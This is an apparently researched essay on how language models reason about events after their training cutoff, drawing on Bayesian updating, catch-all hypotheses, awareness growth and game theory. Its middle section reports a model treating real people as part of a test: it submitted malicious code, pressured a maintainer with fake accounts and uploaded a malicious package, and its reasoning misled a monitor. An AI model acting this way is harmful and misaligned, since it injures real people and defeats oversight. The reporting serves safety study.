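These examples come from one user, so they don't show how common the problem was. The user also found that Gemini 3 nearly always reached a reasonable answer after wasting some effort. But a reasonable answer can hide the misreading from anyone who doesn't look at the reasoning. In November 2025, a newsletter writer asked Gemini 3 to edit a factual article about recent events in AI. The model decided that the article was fiction, which gave it little reason to check the facts. It concentrated on flow and internal consistency, and returned its suggestions without mentioning that it had read the article as fiction.

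Bayes' rule can also explain why Karpathy's evidence had so little effect. Suppose Gemini 3 started with only a 1 in 1,000 probability that the year was 2025. If it was 2025, Karpathy would certainly have been able to produce articles from that year. If it was 2024, suppose there was a 1 per cent chance that a user would forge some. After seeing the articles, the model should give 2025 a probability of about 9 per cent, so forgery is still the better explanation. More articles would hardly help, because someone willing to forge one may well forge ten. If the model had started at 90 per cent, the same articles would have raised the probability to 99.9 per cent.

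The main mistake was probably the starting estimate of 1 in 1,000, which is far too low. Developers release models after their cutoffs, so a model should expect a date after its cutoff in almost every conversation. Sometimes that date isn't the real one, because people write fiction set in the future and researchers sometimes put false dates in prompts. But a date a year after the cutoff is ordinary.

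How easily evidence can correct a model also depends on which alternative explanation it suspects. Gemini 3 suspected Karpathy of forgery, and its own search tool settled the question because he could not easily have forged the results. In the February excerpts, the model suspected that the search results were part of a simulation too. This suspicion is much harder to remove, because a good enough simulation could produce any evidence. If the evidence is as likely in a simulation as in reality, then by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the probability of a simulation.

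### When a model takes real people for part of a test

Treating reality as a test is more dangerous when a model can act. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The model submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. It described its targets as part of the exercise.

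Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, later replayed the incident without internet access and asked the model whether the maintainer was real. In the answers of the models they tested, they identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One kind relied on the date. In 12 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited clocks or certificates that showed 2026, and one answer called these timestamps "future-dated". The timestamps were correct, and Mythos 5 had only come into use in June 2026. In another 1 per cent, it argued that independent sources agreeing on dates in mid-2026 pointed to a very thorough simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a lack of inconsistencies is evidence against a simulation.

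Based on the reported frequencies, the two arguments about dates made up between 2 and 3 per cent of Mythos 5's invalid justifications. The most common invalid justification, given in 90 per cent of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also use.

Correcting the date probably would not have stopped the attack either. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the model's summary of its earlier work to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person and outside the exercise. Even with 16 such edits, the model continued the attack in all 25 replays. They describe this as motivated reasoning, in which the model tends towards conclusions that let it continue its task. On that view, the date was one of many premises the model accepted because they supported continuing.

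Anthropic found a similar bias in another incident. Mythos 5 was told that it had no internet access during a security test, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the real internet. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository most people use to install Python software. Anthropic later showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1 per cent of its steps. When investigators stopped a replay and asked the model how likely it was that its target was real, it answered 5 per cent, citing a "simulated clock" as one of its reasons. When they asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent.

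Mythos 5 had more reason than Gemini 3 to doubt the evidence, because its instructions said it was in a simulation. But the 79 per cent figure suggests that Mythos 5 could recognise most of the evidence and that the context changed how it interpreted what it saw. The same may be true of Gemini 3, which accepted Karpathy's headlines as soon as it had confirmed the date.

Treating a post-cutoff date as a sign of a test is a safety problem because models see such dates in real use too. A model that reasons this way always has some reason to think its actions can't hurt anyone, and that reason seems stronger the longer the model stays in service. Such beliefs also occur outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models appeared to think they were in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic from deployed models, though it isn't known how often dates played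 a part.

False beliefs of this kind can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take harmful behaviour seriously even when a model describes its environment as a simulation, since models have described the real world the same way.

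### The case for denial

A model that believed everything users told it would be no better than one that denies unfamiliar events. Many startling claims are false, and even a true one can come with false evidence, so a model is sometimes right to be suspicious. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* reports that viral photographs of Maduro under armed guard were forgeries, although the White House had confirmed the capture. PolitiFact found signs of AI generation in images of a protest and of people celebrating.

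Developers also deliberately train models to resist false premises, but the models still have trouble with them. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on each day's BBC news for two weeks in February 2026. The chatbots could search the web, and the questions included the date. Most scored between 88 and 96 per cent on ordinary multiple-choice questions. When the questions contained a subtle false detail, accuracy fell to between 19 and 70 per cent, and the worst chatbot accepted the invented facts 64 per cent of the time. A developer who reads these results might well prefer a model that is too sceptical.

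This is a good argument for doubt, but not for denial. If only 5 per cent of startling claims are true, "I doubt it" is the right response, and a model that says "That didn't happen" is claiming more than it knows. A model can also doubt the evidence without denying the event. On 3 January, it could have said that a photograph was probably fake without saying anything about whether US forces had captured Maduro.

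The 5 per cent may be too low, because the relevant figure is the share of questions that concern real events, not the share of claims that are true. Suppose people invent 19 startling stories for every real event, but a real event prompts a hundred times as many questions as an invented one. Then 100 of every 119 questions, or 84 per cent, are about something that happened. These numbers are made up, and some hoaxes spread widely, but millions of people do ask about the same event on the day it happens.

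A chatbot can resist false premises without habitually denying things. In the tests by Suzgun and colleagues, the chatbot that was best at spotting false premises caught 80 per cent of them but ranked second in accuracy on those questions. The most accurate one caught just 59 per cent and made up for it by being better at finding the facts. Chatbots that had searched also rarely rejected what they found. The researchers classified 123 errors, about 1 per cent of all 12,600 answers, as cases in which a chatbot overrode the retrieved evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. The rate could be higher in conversation, because the multiple-choice format gave the chatbots little opportunity to deny an event outright.

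*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether scepticism helps models judge recent claims when they have no search tool. Seven models labelled about 6,000 true and false claims, mostly from fact-checking websites, as true, false or unknown. The paper compares their results on claims from before 2024, which they could have learned about, with their results on claims from 2025. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025 and now have successors.

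The table shows how often each model answered "unknown" and its Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely its verdicts match the truth. A coefficient of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Correlation, older claims | Correlation, 2025 claims | "Unknown", older claims | "Unknown", 2025 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.471 | 0.291 | 6% | 9% |
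| GPT-4o | 0.405 | −0.022 | 8% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.396 | 0.085 | 8% | 19% |
| Moonshot-V1 | 0.377 | 0.183 | 7% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.360 | −0.066 | 8% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.332 | 0.003 | 11% | 29% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.296 | 0.040 | 11% | 21% |

For four of the seven models, the correlation on recent claims was close to zero. GPT-4o's verdict that a claim from 2025 was false was practically no evidence that the claim was false. The models did adjust somewhat to the limits of their knowledge by answering "unknown" more often, but GPT-4o still gave a definite verdict on 71 per cent of the recent claims.

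Yang and colleagues don't report wrong "true" and wrong "false" verdicts separately, so these results don't show how many of the errors were denials. A model can also be right most of the time and still have a correlation of zero. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are false and a model calls all 100 false. It is right 80 per cent of the time, but its correlation counts as zero because it gives the same verdict on true and false claims. Its F1 score, which averages performance on true and false claims, would be 44 per cent. GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 70 per cent on the older claims to 49 per cent on the recent ones.

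Those 80 correct answers do not justify denial, because they come entirely from the share of false claims in the collection. The model would be wrong about all 20 real events, which are the cases in which a user most needs the news.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Moonshot-V1 kept some ability to tell true claims from false ones. Yang and colleagues attribute Claude's strong overall results partly to its recent release, which gave it newer knowledge. Some recent claims can also be judged on general knowledge. For example, a model can reasonably reject a medical claim that contradicts basic biology, whatever its date, because that judgment doesn't depend on records the model lacks.

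Yang and colleagues then gave GPT-4o and Moonshot-V1 a web search tool and retested them on claims they had got wrong. GPT-4o corrected 53 per cent of its errors and Moonshot-V1 60 per cent. To save money, they did not retest claims the models had already judged correctly, so the experiment did not test whether searching also introduced new mistakes.

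## Probabilities for what has not been conceived

In the earlier Bayesian calculation, the model could give the Halden accord a starting probability of 50 per cent only because a user had mentioned it. Before anyone mentions the accord, the model has no starting probability for it, and Bayesian updating can't supply one.

That method is conditioning. Someone who learns that A is true drops every state in which A is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to one. The new probability of B is P(A and B) / P(A). Suppose a model considers only two candidates for finance minister in December: Orla Venn, with probability 0.9, and the interior minister, with probability 0.1. New evidence can move probability between these two, but not to Ilse Marrin, Venn's real successor, because no state in the model's state space has her in the office. If a newspaper reports that neither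 Venn nor the interior minister has the job, P(A) is zero and the formula is undefined.

Adding Marrin with probability zero wouldn't help, because conditioning only rescales probabilities, so zero stays zero. It would also misdescribe the model as certain that she isn't the minister. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) distinguishes such certainty from unawareness. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) observes that under conditioning a person's universe of possibilities can only shrink, although everyone has gotten used to things that were once inconceivable.

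A model can reserve some probability for possibilities missing from its state space. It can also enlarge that space when something new turns up, but then it needs a rule for moving probability to the new possibility.

### Reserving probability for "something else"

In a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted as *The "catch-all" factor* (2015), the statistician G.A. Barnard said that probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility, and that nobody can ever list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. A catch-all hypothesis, "something I have not thought of", covers the missing possibilities and has a probability of its own.

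The term comes from a 1970 work by the philosopher Abner Shimony. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson 2024) illustrates the idea with a wrapped book. The recipient thinks it could be a novel or a collection of poems and has never heard of short stories. If she also allows for "something else", her three options cover every case. When she later hears of short stories, "something else" splits into "short stories" and a smaller "something else". The state space as a whole stays the same, so conditioning still works.

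Shimony proposed that each investigation assign probabilities only within its own limited set of hypotheses, leaving the catch-all out of the calculation. Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, agreed in 1990 and wrote of the catch-all's "utter intractability". His main difficulty was with its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true.

For example, suppose that the cost of repairing undersea cables halves between June and December. A model considers two explanations, calm weather and a newly built repair ship, gives each a probability of 0.4, and reserves 0.2 for something else. Calm weather would produce such a fall with probability 0.3, and a new ship with probability 0.2. To update, the model also needs the probability of the fall given "something else". This is a weighted average over all the explanations it hasn't thought of, so it can't list them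 or work out their weights. An agreement to share repair ships would make the fall very likely, but most other new developments would be unrelated to repair costs. The table shows how much the result of the update depends on the missing probability.

| Probability of the fall given "something else" | Calm weather | New ship | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 36% | 9% |
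| 0.9 | 32% | 21% | 47% |

In every row, calm weather is one and a half times as likely as a new ship. The model can therefore compare the explanations it has thought of, but it can't tell whether either is likely to be right.

De Canson replies that people can know useful things about a catch-all without knowing what is in it. If the book comes from a lover of experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect something other than a novel or poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories failed has reason to doubt the present ones. De Canson adds that ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to assess, as when the recipient has no idea whether her friend prefers novels or poetry.

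This reply works well for some of the catch-alls a language model needs. "Someone I have never heard of is finance minister" specifies the job but not the person, so a headline about the new minister's first budget is likely whoever that person is. Every post-cutoff event, whatever its content, is also certain to be absent from the training data. The reply doesn't help with the repair costs, because there "something else" could be almost anything.

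Steele and Stefánsson raise a more basic doubt in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021). A catch-all contains everything outside a person's list, so the person seems to need a complete set of possibilities to subtract the list from, including some they can't articulate. But Steele and Stefánsson admit that this objection may rule out too much, since people have degrees of belief in many propositions whose meaning they couldn't spell out.

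Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, include a catch-all but represent it by a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. When a new theory is proposed, they divide the catch-all into that theory and a new catch-all. Under standard conditions, a Bayesian whose list includes the true hypothesis will come to believe it with enough data. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal does not guarantee this, and offers a modified version that guarantees a form of it.

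Karni and Vierø (2017), in *Awareness of unawareness*, give the catch-all a definite probability and derive it from how willing a person is to bet that something new will turn up. In their model, a state specifies the outcome of every available action. With two actions and two known outcomes, there are four states. Adding "none of the above" as a third outcome makes nine, and in five of these at least one action leads to something unknown. The probability of the catch-all is the total probability of those five states.

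Karni and Vierø also let people assign a value to an unknown outcome, which they may fear or find exciting. Their example is a choice between the familiar sea route to India and an untried one to the west. Suppose a captain assigns a value of 1 to reaching India and 0 to sinking. On the familiar route, she reaches India with probability 0.8 and sinks with probability 0.2. On the western route, she reaches India with probability 0.6, sinks with probability 0.2 and meets something unforeseen with probability 0.2. She should go west only if she values the unforeseen outcome more than reaching India.

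A discovery can shrink the catch-all, enlarge it or leave it unchanged. Karni and Vierø note that each newly explored region of the Earth left fewer to explore, whereas the discovery of DNA's structure raised questions that nobody had asked before. If a language model already had a fairly reliable estimate of how many agreements governments sign in five months, learning of one new agreement should hardly change its estimate of how many others were signed. If its estimate was very uncertain, the new agreement is a reason to raise it.

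This theory can identify the probability that a person's choices reveal, but not whether that probability is reasonable. To judge that, a model needs evidence about how often new things appear.

### What turnover rates show

According to Steele and Stefánsson, Grant and Quiggin's later work based the catch-all's probability on a person's past experience of limited awareness. A language model can use the experience recorded in its training data. For public offices, it can use the turnover rate, which is the average number of times an office changes hands in a year.

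Suppose finance ministers change at a rate of 0.25 a year, or once every four years on average. If the risk is constant, the chance of at least one change in *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.25*t*). For five months (*t* = 5/12), this gives 9.9 per cent, close to the one in ten used earlier. The table applies the same rate to 200 independent offices.

| Time since the cutoff | Chance that one office has changed hands | Expected number changed out of 200 | Chance that none has changed |
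|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 4 | 1 in 64 |
| 5 months | 10% | 20 | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| 12 months | 22% | 44 | Practically zero |
| 24 months | 39% | 79 | Practically zero |

As with the hundred ministers earlier, a model that names all 200 from memory after five months is probably right about each one, but its list almost certainly contains at least one error. The philosopher David Makinson described a similar case in 1965, in which an author believes every sentence in a book but admits in the preface that some must be wrong.

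At this rate, a change in a single office becomes more likely than not only after about two years and nine months, so "unchanged" is the best guess until then. An out-of-date model will therefore usually be right about any one minister, which may be partly why it is hard to notice that the model answers from memory.

The calculation assumes that offices change hands independently and at a steady rate, but elections violate both assumptions. Suppose the 200 offices belong to 20 governments with ten ministers each, and all ten always leave together. The expected number of changes is still about 20, but the chance of no changes rises from one in a billion to one in eight. If a model's training data indicates that a country had an election due in September, the model should also use a much higher rate for that country than for one whose government has just taken office.

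The probability of the catch-all is lower than the probability of a new officeholder that turnover gives, because the successor may be a politician the model could name. If three in ten new finance ministers had hardly appeared in the news before their appointment, the chance that someone the model could not name now holds Venn's office is 0.3 × 9.9 per cent, or about 3 per cent. The other 7 per cent is the chance that the office has passed to someone it could name.

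The same method works for things that have no predecessor. If the training data show that governments sign about twelve notable agreements a year, a model should expect about five in five months. If the rate is steady and the signings are independent, the chance of none in that time is e^(−5), or about 0.7 per cent.

### What a sample shows about unseen types

Another method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a type not yet seen. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

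Suppose a sample contains 20 news reports, each about one international agreement. One agreement appears in seven reports, another in five, another in three and another in two. Three more appear once each. The chance that the next report is about an agreement not in the sample is roughly 3/20, or 15 per cent.

We can see why this works by removing the reports one at a time and checking whether the agreement in each also appears among the other 19. It does for 17 of the reports, but not for the other three. So in 15 per cent of these trials, the removed report would have been about something new to a reader of the other 19.

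The estimate measures the share of reports, not the number of agreements. The missing 15 per cent might belong to one agreement that the sample happened to miss, or to fifty obscure ones.

It also assumes that the next report comes from the same source as the sample, with every agreement as likely to appear as before. This is reasonable for someone drawing more reports from the June 2026 archive, but false for a model answering questions in December. Six governments signed the Halden accord in September, so no sample from June, however large, could have contained it.

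A larger sample can even make the estimate more misleading. As the training data includes more reports from before the cutoff, almost every agreement appears many times, and the share appearing only once falls towards zero. If a million reports contain 200 agreements that appear only once, the Good–Turing estimate is 0.02 per cent. This may be right for another report from the same period, but by December perhaps 8 per cent of reports on agreements concern ones signed since June.

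Developers could get a better estimate by dividing the data by date. They could take 500 reports from June 2026 and count how many are about agreements that did not appear in any report up to the end of January. If 40 are, then 8 per cent of the reports were about agreements no more than about five months old. Unlike the earlier estimate, this one allows for new agreements, though it assumes that the next five months will bring roughly as much novelty as the last five.

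Good–Turing is therefore useful for old things that a model has missed because they are obscure, while turnover rates and dated samples are useful for new things.

### Making room for a newcomer

When the model becomes aware of a new possibility, it has to take probability for it from somewhere. Karni and Vierø's rule, reverse Bayesianism, is that this growth in awareness leaves the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. If P is the probability before the growth and P⁺ the probability after it, then P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B) for any two old possibilities A and B with nonzero probability under P.

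In the earlier example, the model gave Venn 0.9 and the interior minister 0.1. A user then mentions Ilse Marrin as a possible finance minister, and the model gives her 0.5. The rule requires the model to divide the remaining 0.5 between the other two nine to one, as before.

| Finance minister | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Orla Venn | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| The interior minister | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Ilse Marrin | – | 0.5 |

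The name fits because the process is conditioning in reverse. Conditioning on Marrin not being the minister would return the model's probabilities from 0.45 and 0.05 to 0.9 and 0.1.

The rule doesn't determine how much probability Marrin should get. If she got 0.2, the others would get 0.72 and 0.08, and their ratio would be the same. Karni and Vierø compare this with ordinary Bayesian theory, which doesn't determine a person's starting probabilities either. In a conversation, her probability depends largely on how much the model should trust whoever mentioned her.

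A catch-all can provide the probability instead. Schipper imagines someone drawing balls from an urn who assigns probability 1/2 to red, 1/4 to blue and 1/4 to some new colour. After drawing a green ball, the person may leave red and blue unchanged and divide the last quarter between green and colours still unseen. The ratio of red to blue stays at two to one, as the rule requires. A model that had already reserved enough probability for unknown successors could assign some of it to Marrin in the same way, without lowering its probability for Venn.

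Reverse Bayesianism is attractive because it resembles a principle behind conditioning, that learning something should change only the beliefs it bears on. Steele and Stefánsson give an example in which this seems right. You don't know which film a cinema is showing, but you think it is twice as likely to be German as French. You have considered thrillers and comedies, and then realise that it might be a drama. This gives you no reason to change how likely you think German is compared with French.

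### When the new possibility changes the old ones

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails whenever the new possibility is itself evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, your partner claims to be working late, but you see her enter your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely compared with an ordinary friendship, although you had already considered both. Similarly, physicists had compared hypotheses about the speed of light before Einstein, and his special theory of relativity changed which of them seemed likely.

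In their remaining example, you describe familiar possibilities in finer detail. You realise that the film's language might be easy or difficult. You expect an easy film because the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more likely relative to a comedy.

Mahtani (2020) makes a different objection in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, using two examples with the same structure. In one, you are staying with Bob, a tenant in his landlord's flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, and then realise that there might be another tenant. In the other, someone is about to toss a ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, and then learn that on some coins it shows Stonehenge. The exact figures in the "after" row below are illustrative.

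| | The singer | The coin |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Landlord 1/2, Bob 1/2 | Heads 1/2, lion 1/2 |
| New possibility | Another tenant | Stonehenge |
| A sensible result after | Landlord 1/3, Bob 1/3, other tenant 1/3 | Heads 1/2, lion 1/4, Stonehenge 1/4 |
| What stays equally likely | Landlord and Bob | Heads and tails |

At first, "Bob" had the same probability as "a tenant", and "lion" had the same probability as "tails". If every old ratio must stay the same, the other tenant and Stonehenge both get zero. Some ratios therefore have to change, but different ones in each case, although nothing in the starting probabilities distinguishes the two cases. A second tenant makes it more likely that the singer is a tenant, whereas a second design doesn't make tails more likely.

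A language model could meet both patterns. Suppose a model gives the opposition a 10 per cent chance of having taken office since June and expects its economics spokesman to be finance minister if it has. If the model then learns that the opposition has a second candidate for the post, that is like hearing about Stonehenge. The model should divide the 10 per cent between the two candidates, because raising the total would treat the opposition as more likely to have taken office just because it has more candidates for finance minister.

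Defenders of the rule can reply that the old propositions are not really the same after awareness grows, so no ratio between them has changed. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, and Mahtani adds that the rule would have no content if every change in awareness produced new propositions. Defenders can also reply that the person in the film example has merely corrected sloppy reasoning, since they already knew about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the person couldn't have made the inference without first thinking of language difficulty.

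Another option is to split the change into two steps. The person's awareness first grows without changing the ratios, and the person then learns something that does change them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the steps for the person to learn from. This objection seems too strong in the surprise-party example, because the friend's suggestion gives the person a reason to reconsider what they had viewed with suspicion, and working out its consequences takes separate reasoning. But if that reasoning can change any ratio, the rule for the first step doesn't limit the probabilities the person ends up with.

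Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that Mahtani's cases show that stating a rule for assigning probabilities to a person's set of possibilities first requires a theory of how that set changes. This fits the two examples well. Once we know that Stonehenge belongs inside "tails" and that the other tenant belongs beside Bob and the landlord, it is fairly clear which ratio to keep in each case. The difficulty is that we know this from background knowledge about coins and flats, not from the rule.

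Steele and Stefánsson would keep the rule only when the new possibility is evidentially irrelevant to the two old ones. Mahtani shows that a formal version of this restriction still gives the wrong probability in the coin example. Stonehenge is incompatible with both heads and a lion, so the restricted rule keeps the probabilities of heads and a lion equal, which pushes the probability of heads below one half.

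Her own explanation is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they aren't consciously considering. A visitor who has known Bob's small flat for years would be astonished to learn of another tenant, while a first-time visitor to what looks like shared housing would not, even though neither had thought of the possibility. Their different reactions suggest that each already had some disposition towards it, which helps determine the new probabilities.

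Schipper raises a further problem, which arises when people doubt their own starting probabilities. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that two possibilities are equally likely and 10 per cent confident that one is twice as likely as the other. She acts on the view she is most confident in, so she treats them as equally likely. Then she becomes aware of something new. The first view can be extended to cover it in ten ways, and she divides her 90 per cent equally among them, giving each 9 per cent. The second view can be extended in only one way, which keeps the full 10 per cent. She is now most confident in the second view, so her ratio between the two possibilities jumps from 1:1 to 2:1, even though she revised each view by the rule. The ratio would not change if she averaged all the views, weighted by her confidence in each, instead of acting on only one.

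### What a new name tells a model

Mahtani's explanation works for an unconsidered possibility such as Venn's resignation. Once prompted to consider that ministers leave office, the model should use the turnover rate and needs no special rule about newcomers. She doesn't claim that her account covers radically new concepts, so it is less helpful for an unnamed entity of an unfamiliar kind.

Reverse Bayesianism works best when a model learns of something unrelated to the question. Learning of an agreement on repair ships gives the model no reason to think that an interest rate of 3.25 per cent has become more likely relative to 2.75 per cent. The ratios between the probabilities of the nine rates it considered earlier should therefore stay the same. The rule fails for the fall in repair costs, because an agreement that makes ships easier to share might also make the weather matter less.

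It can also fail for Venn. Suppose a user mentions a corruption scandal at the finance ministry that began after the cutoff, and the model assigns the report a 50 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, the model assigns Venn a 20 per cent chance of still being minister and the interior minister an 80 per cent chance of having replaced her. If it is false, the old figures of 90 and 10 per cent apply. Venn's probability is now 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 55 per cent, and the interior minister's is 45 per cent. The ratio between them has fallen from 9:1 to about 1.2:1.

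News of a successor needs a different treatment because it can rule out an old possibility. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the original theory to such discoveries. If a model learns for certain that Marrin has replaced Venn, Venn's probability becomes zero and the old ratio can't be preserved. If the report is uncertain, the split of 0.45 and 0.05 is probably still too favourable to Venn. Even a report that names the wrong successor makes it less likely that Venn is still in office, because the user may well be right that there is a successor.

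Schipper expects the rule to be more plausible for ordinary discoveries than for transformative ones, which can undermine the basis of a person's earlier beliefs. A new minister is an ordinary discovery. COVID-19 would have been transformative for a model whose training data ended in mid-2019, because it changed the relative likelihood of events in travel, employment and politics that the model could already describe.

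Even an ordinary new name can affect unrelated questions if the date is uncertain. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to its cutoff being one month ago and twelve months ago. A user then mentions an agreement that the model can identify as new. If governments sign agreements at a steady rate and users mention them in proportion, such a mention is twelve times as likely after twelve months as after one. The probability of the longer gap therefore rises from 50 to 92 per cent. With a turnover rate of 0.25 a year, the probability that Venn is still minister falls from 88 to 79 per cent, although the agreement has nothing to do with her. If the system prompt had given the date, the news would not have changed that probability.

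## Learning of an event from someone who knows more

How much probability a model should give to a minister or agreement it has just heard of depends largely on who mentioned it and why. Game theorists study questions like this, and some have extended their methods to players who have different possibilities in mind. These extended methods suit a conversation between a user who has read the autumn's news and a model whose knowledge ends in June.

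### Games in which a player misses a move

In a game with incomplete information, players lack some facts but can list what those facts might be. A poker player can't see her opponent's cards, but she knows every hand the opponent could hold. The economist John Harsanyi showed how to turn many kinds of uncertainty about a game into this kind. But Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, point out that such techniques assume every player is aware of all possible moves. In a game with unawareness, each player reasons about the game as she conceives it, and her version may leave out moves or even other players.

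Halpern and Rêgo start with a two-player game. The story here is invented, but the moves and payoffs are theirs. A user needs a letter to the finance minister. A letter she writes herself is worth 1 to her. A letter from a model is worth 2 if the model looks up who the minister is and 0 if it relies on memory. The model prefers to look it up. A user who knows all this gives the job to the model. A user who has never considered that a model can look things up thinks its letter can only be worth 0, so she writes the letter herself.

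A player's choice also depends on what she believes the other player is aware of. Suppose the user knows that the model could look up the minister but thinks there is a probability *p* that the model isn't aware of this option. Giving it the job is then worth 2(1 − *p*) to her on average. If *p* is more than one half, she writes the letter herself, even if the model would have looked up the name.

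A single diagram can't describe such a game, because the players have different games in mind. Schipper compares several solutions using an example by the game theorist Yossi Feinberg. Alice, a baker, has to deliver pastries to Bob's coffee shop on Monday. Bob notices unexpected roadwork that morning and can phone her to arrange a later delivery. Alice's worker Carol noticed the roadwork on Sunday and can email Alice about it, but Bob doesn't know that Carol exists. This takes three game trees, which are diagrams of the possible moves:

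- The smallest tree has no roadwork, and Alice reasons within it if nobody tells her.
- Bob's tree adds the roadwork and his phone call.
- The largest tree also adds Carol and her email.

Bob thinks Alice will reason within the smallest tree unless he phones. He is wrong if Carol has sent her email, because Alice then reasons within the largest tree and can notice that Bob could have phoned but didn't.

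Feinberg writes out what each player thinks of the game, what each thinks the others think of it, and so on without end. Halpern and Rêgo instead specify, for each point in each tree, the tree within which the player then reasons. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2009) allows for a player who, at a point in one tree, considers only points in a poorer tree, much as in their lattice of state spaces. In all three approaches, a message can move its receiver to a richer tree, as Bob's phone call does for Alice and a user's question about the Halden accord does for a model.

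Users can misjudge a model's awareness, as Bob misjudges Alice's. A user who assumes a chatbot has read today's news has no reason to mention the accord when asking how countries share cable-repair ships. The model then keeps reasoning from the poorer tree, although the user could have told it about the accord in one sentence.

Halpern and Rêgo also describe players who suspect they are missing something. Such a player adds a "virtual move" to her own tree to represent a move she can't describe but believes someone can make. She may have no idea what would follow it, so she estimates how good or bad the result would be for her. Halpern and Rêgo compare this to a chess program, which explores moves up to some point and then scores the position it has reached. A country that suspects its enemy has a new weapon can't plan a defence against that weapon, but it can expect a bad outcome and offer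 peace. A player can also add virtual moves for herself, and may delay a decision because she expects to learn of new options. Virtual moves can be mistaken, since the enemy may have no new weapon.

A model could use a virtual move to represent the possibility that something has happened since June that would change its answer. If it is drafting a contract for cable repairs, it can't mention an accord it doesn't know about, but it can estimate how much harm missing such an agreement would do, and ask the user about recent changes if the harm could be serious.

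Game theorists often predict play with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Schipper doubts that this suits most games with unawareness. The usual justification for it is that players learn each other's strategies through repeated play, but players can't have learned how others use a move that they themselves had never thought of. He favours methods that include forward induction, in which a surprised player considers what the other player was trying to achieve. If someone makes you aware of a possibility, their decision to do so is also evidence.

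The same applies to what users tell a model. If a user asks the model for its opinion of the Halden accord, the simplest explanation is that the user has heard of such an accord. But a user who says that the developer lifted a safety restriction yesterday, and then asks for help that the restriction forbids, has an obvious motive for making this up.

### A sale that both sides expect to profit from

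In Schipper's example of the $100 share, only the owner is aware of the lawsuit that would lower its value by $20, and only the buyer is aware of the innovation that would raise it by $20. Each event has a 50% chance of happening, so the owner values a share at ½ × $80 + ½ × $100 = $90, and the buyer values it at ½ × $120 + ½ × $100 = $110.

| | What they consider | Average value of a share | What they think it is worth to the other side |
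|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Lawsuit | $90 | $100 |
| Buyer | Innovation | $110 | $100 |
| Someone aware of both | Lawsuit and innovation | $100 | – |

At a price of $100, each side expects to gain $10 from the sale. Ordinary uncertainty can't produce this result if both sides start from the same probabilities. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that, in that case, it can't be common knowledge that both sides are willing to trade unless both are indifferent. Roughly, each would take the other's eagerness as a warning. In Schipper's example, neither side sees such a warning because each thinks the other doesn't mind whether the sale goes ahead.

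A tax of $1 a share, paid by the buyer, is enough to end the trade. If the buyer still wants the share at a total cost of $101, the owner can no longer suppose that the buyer is indifferent at $100. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper proved that two sides whose beliefs fit a common set of starting probabilities can't be commonly certain that both strictly want to trade. Schipper concludes that even a tiny cost rules out this kind of speculation. He also takes the result to show that unawareness doesn't make every kind of behaviour possible.

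The tax matters because it makes the buyer's willingness to buy informative. Suppose an owner asks a model whether to accept $101 for a share worth $100 by every figure the model has. The model should consider that the buyer may know of something that has happened since June.

The owner also has a reason to keep quiet about the lawsuit. If he mentioned it, the buyer's valuation would fall from $110 to $100, and she would no longer expect to gain from the sale. The owner, who is unaware of the innovation, would expect it to fall to $90.

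### What silence shows

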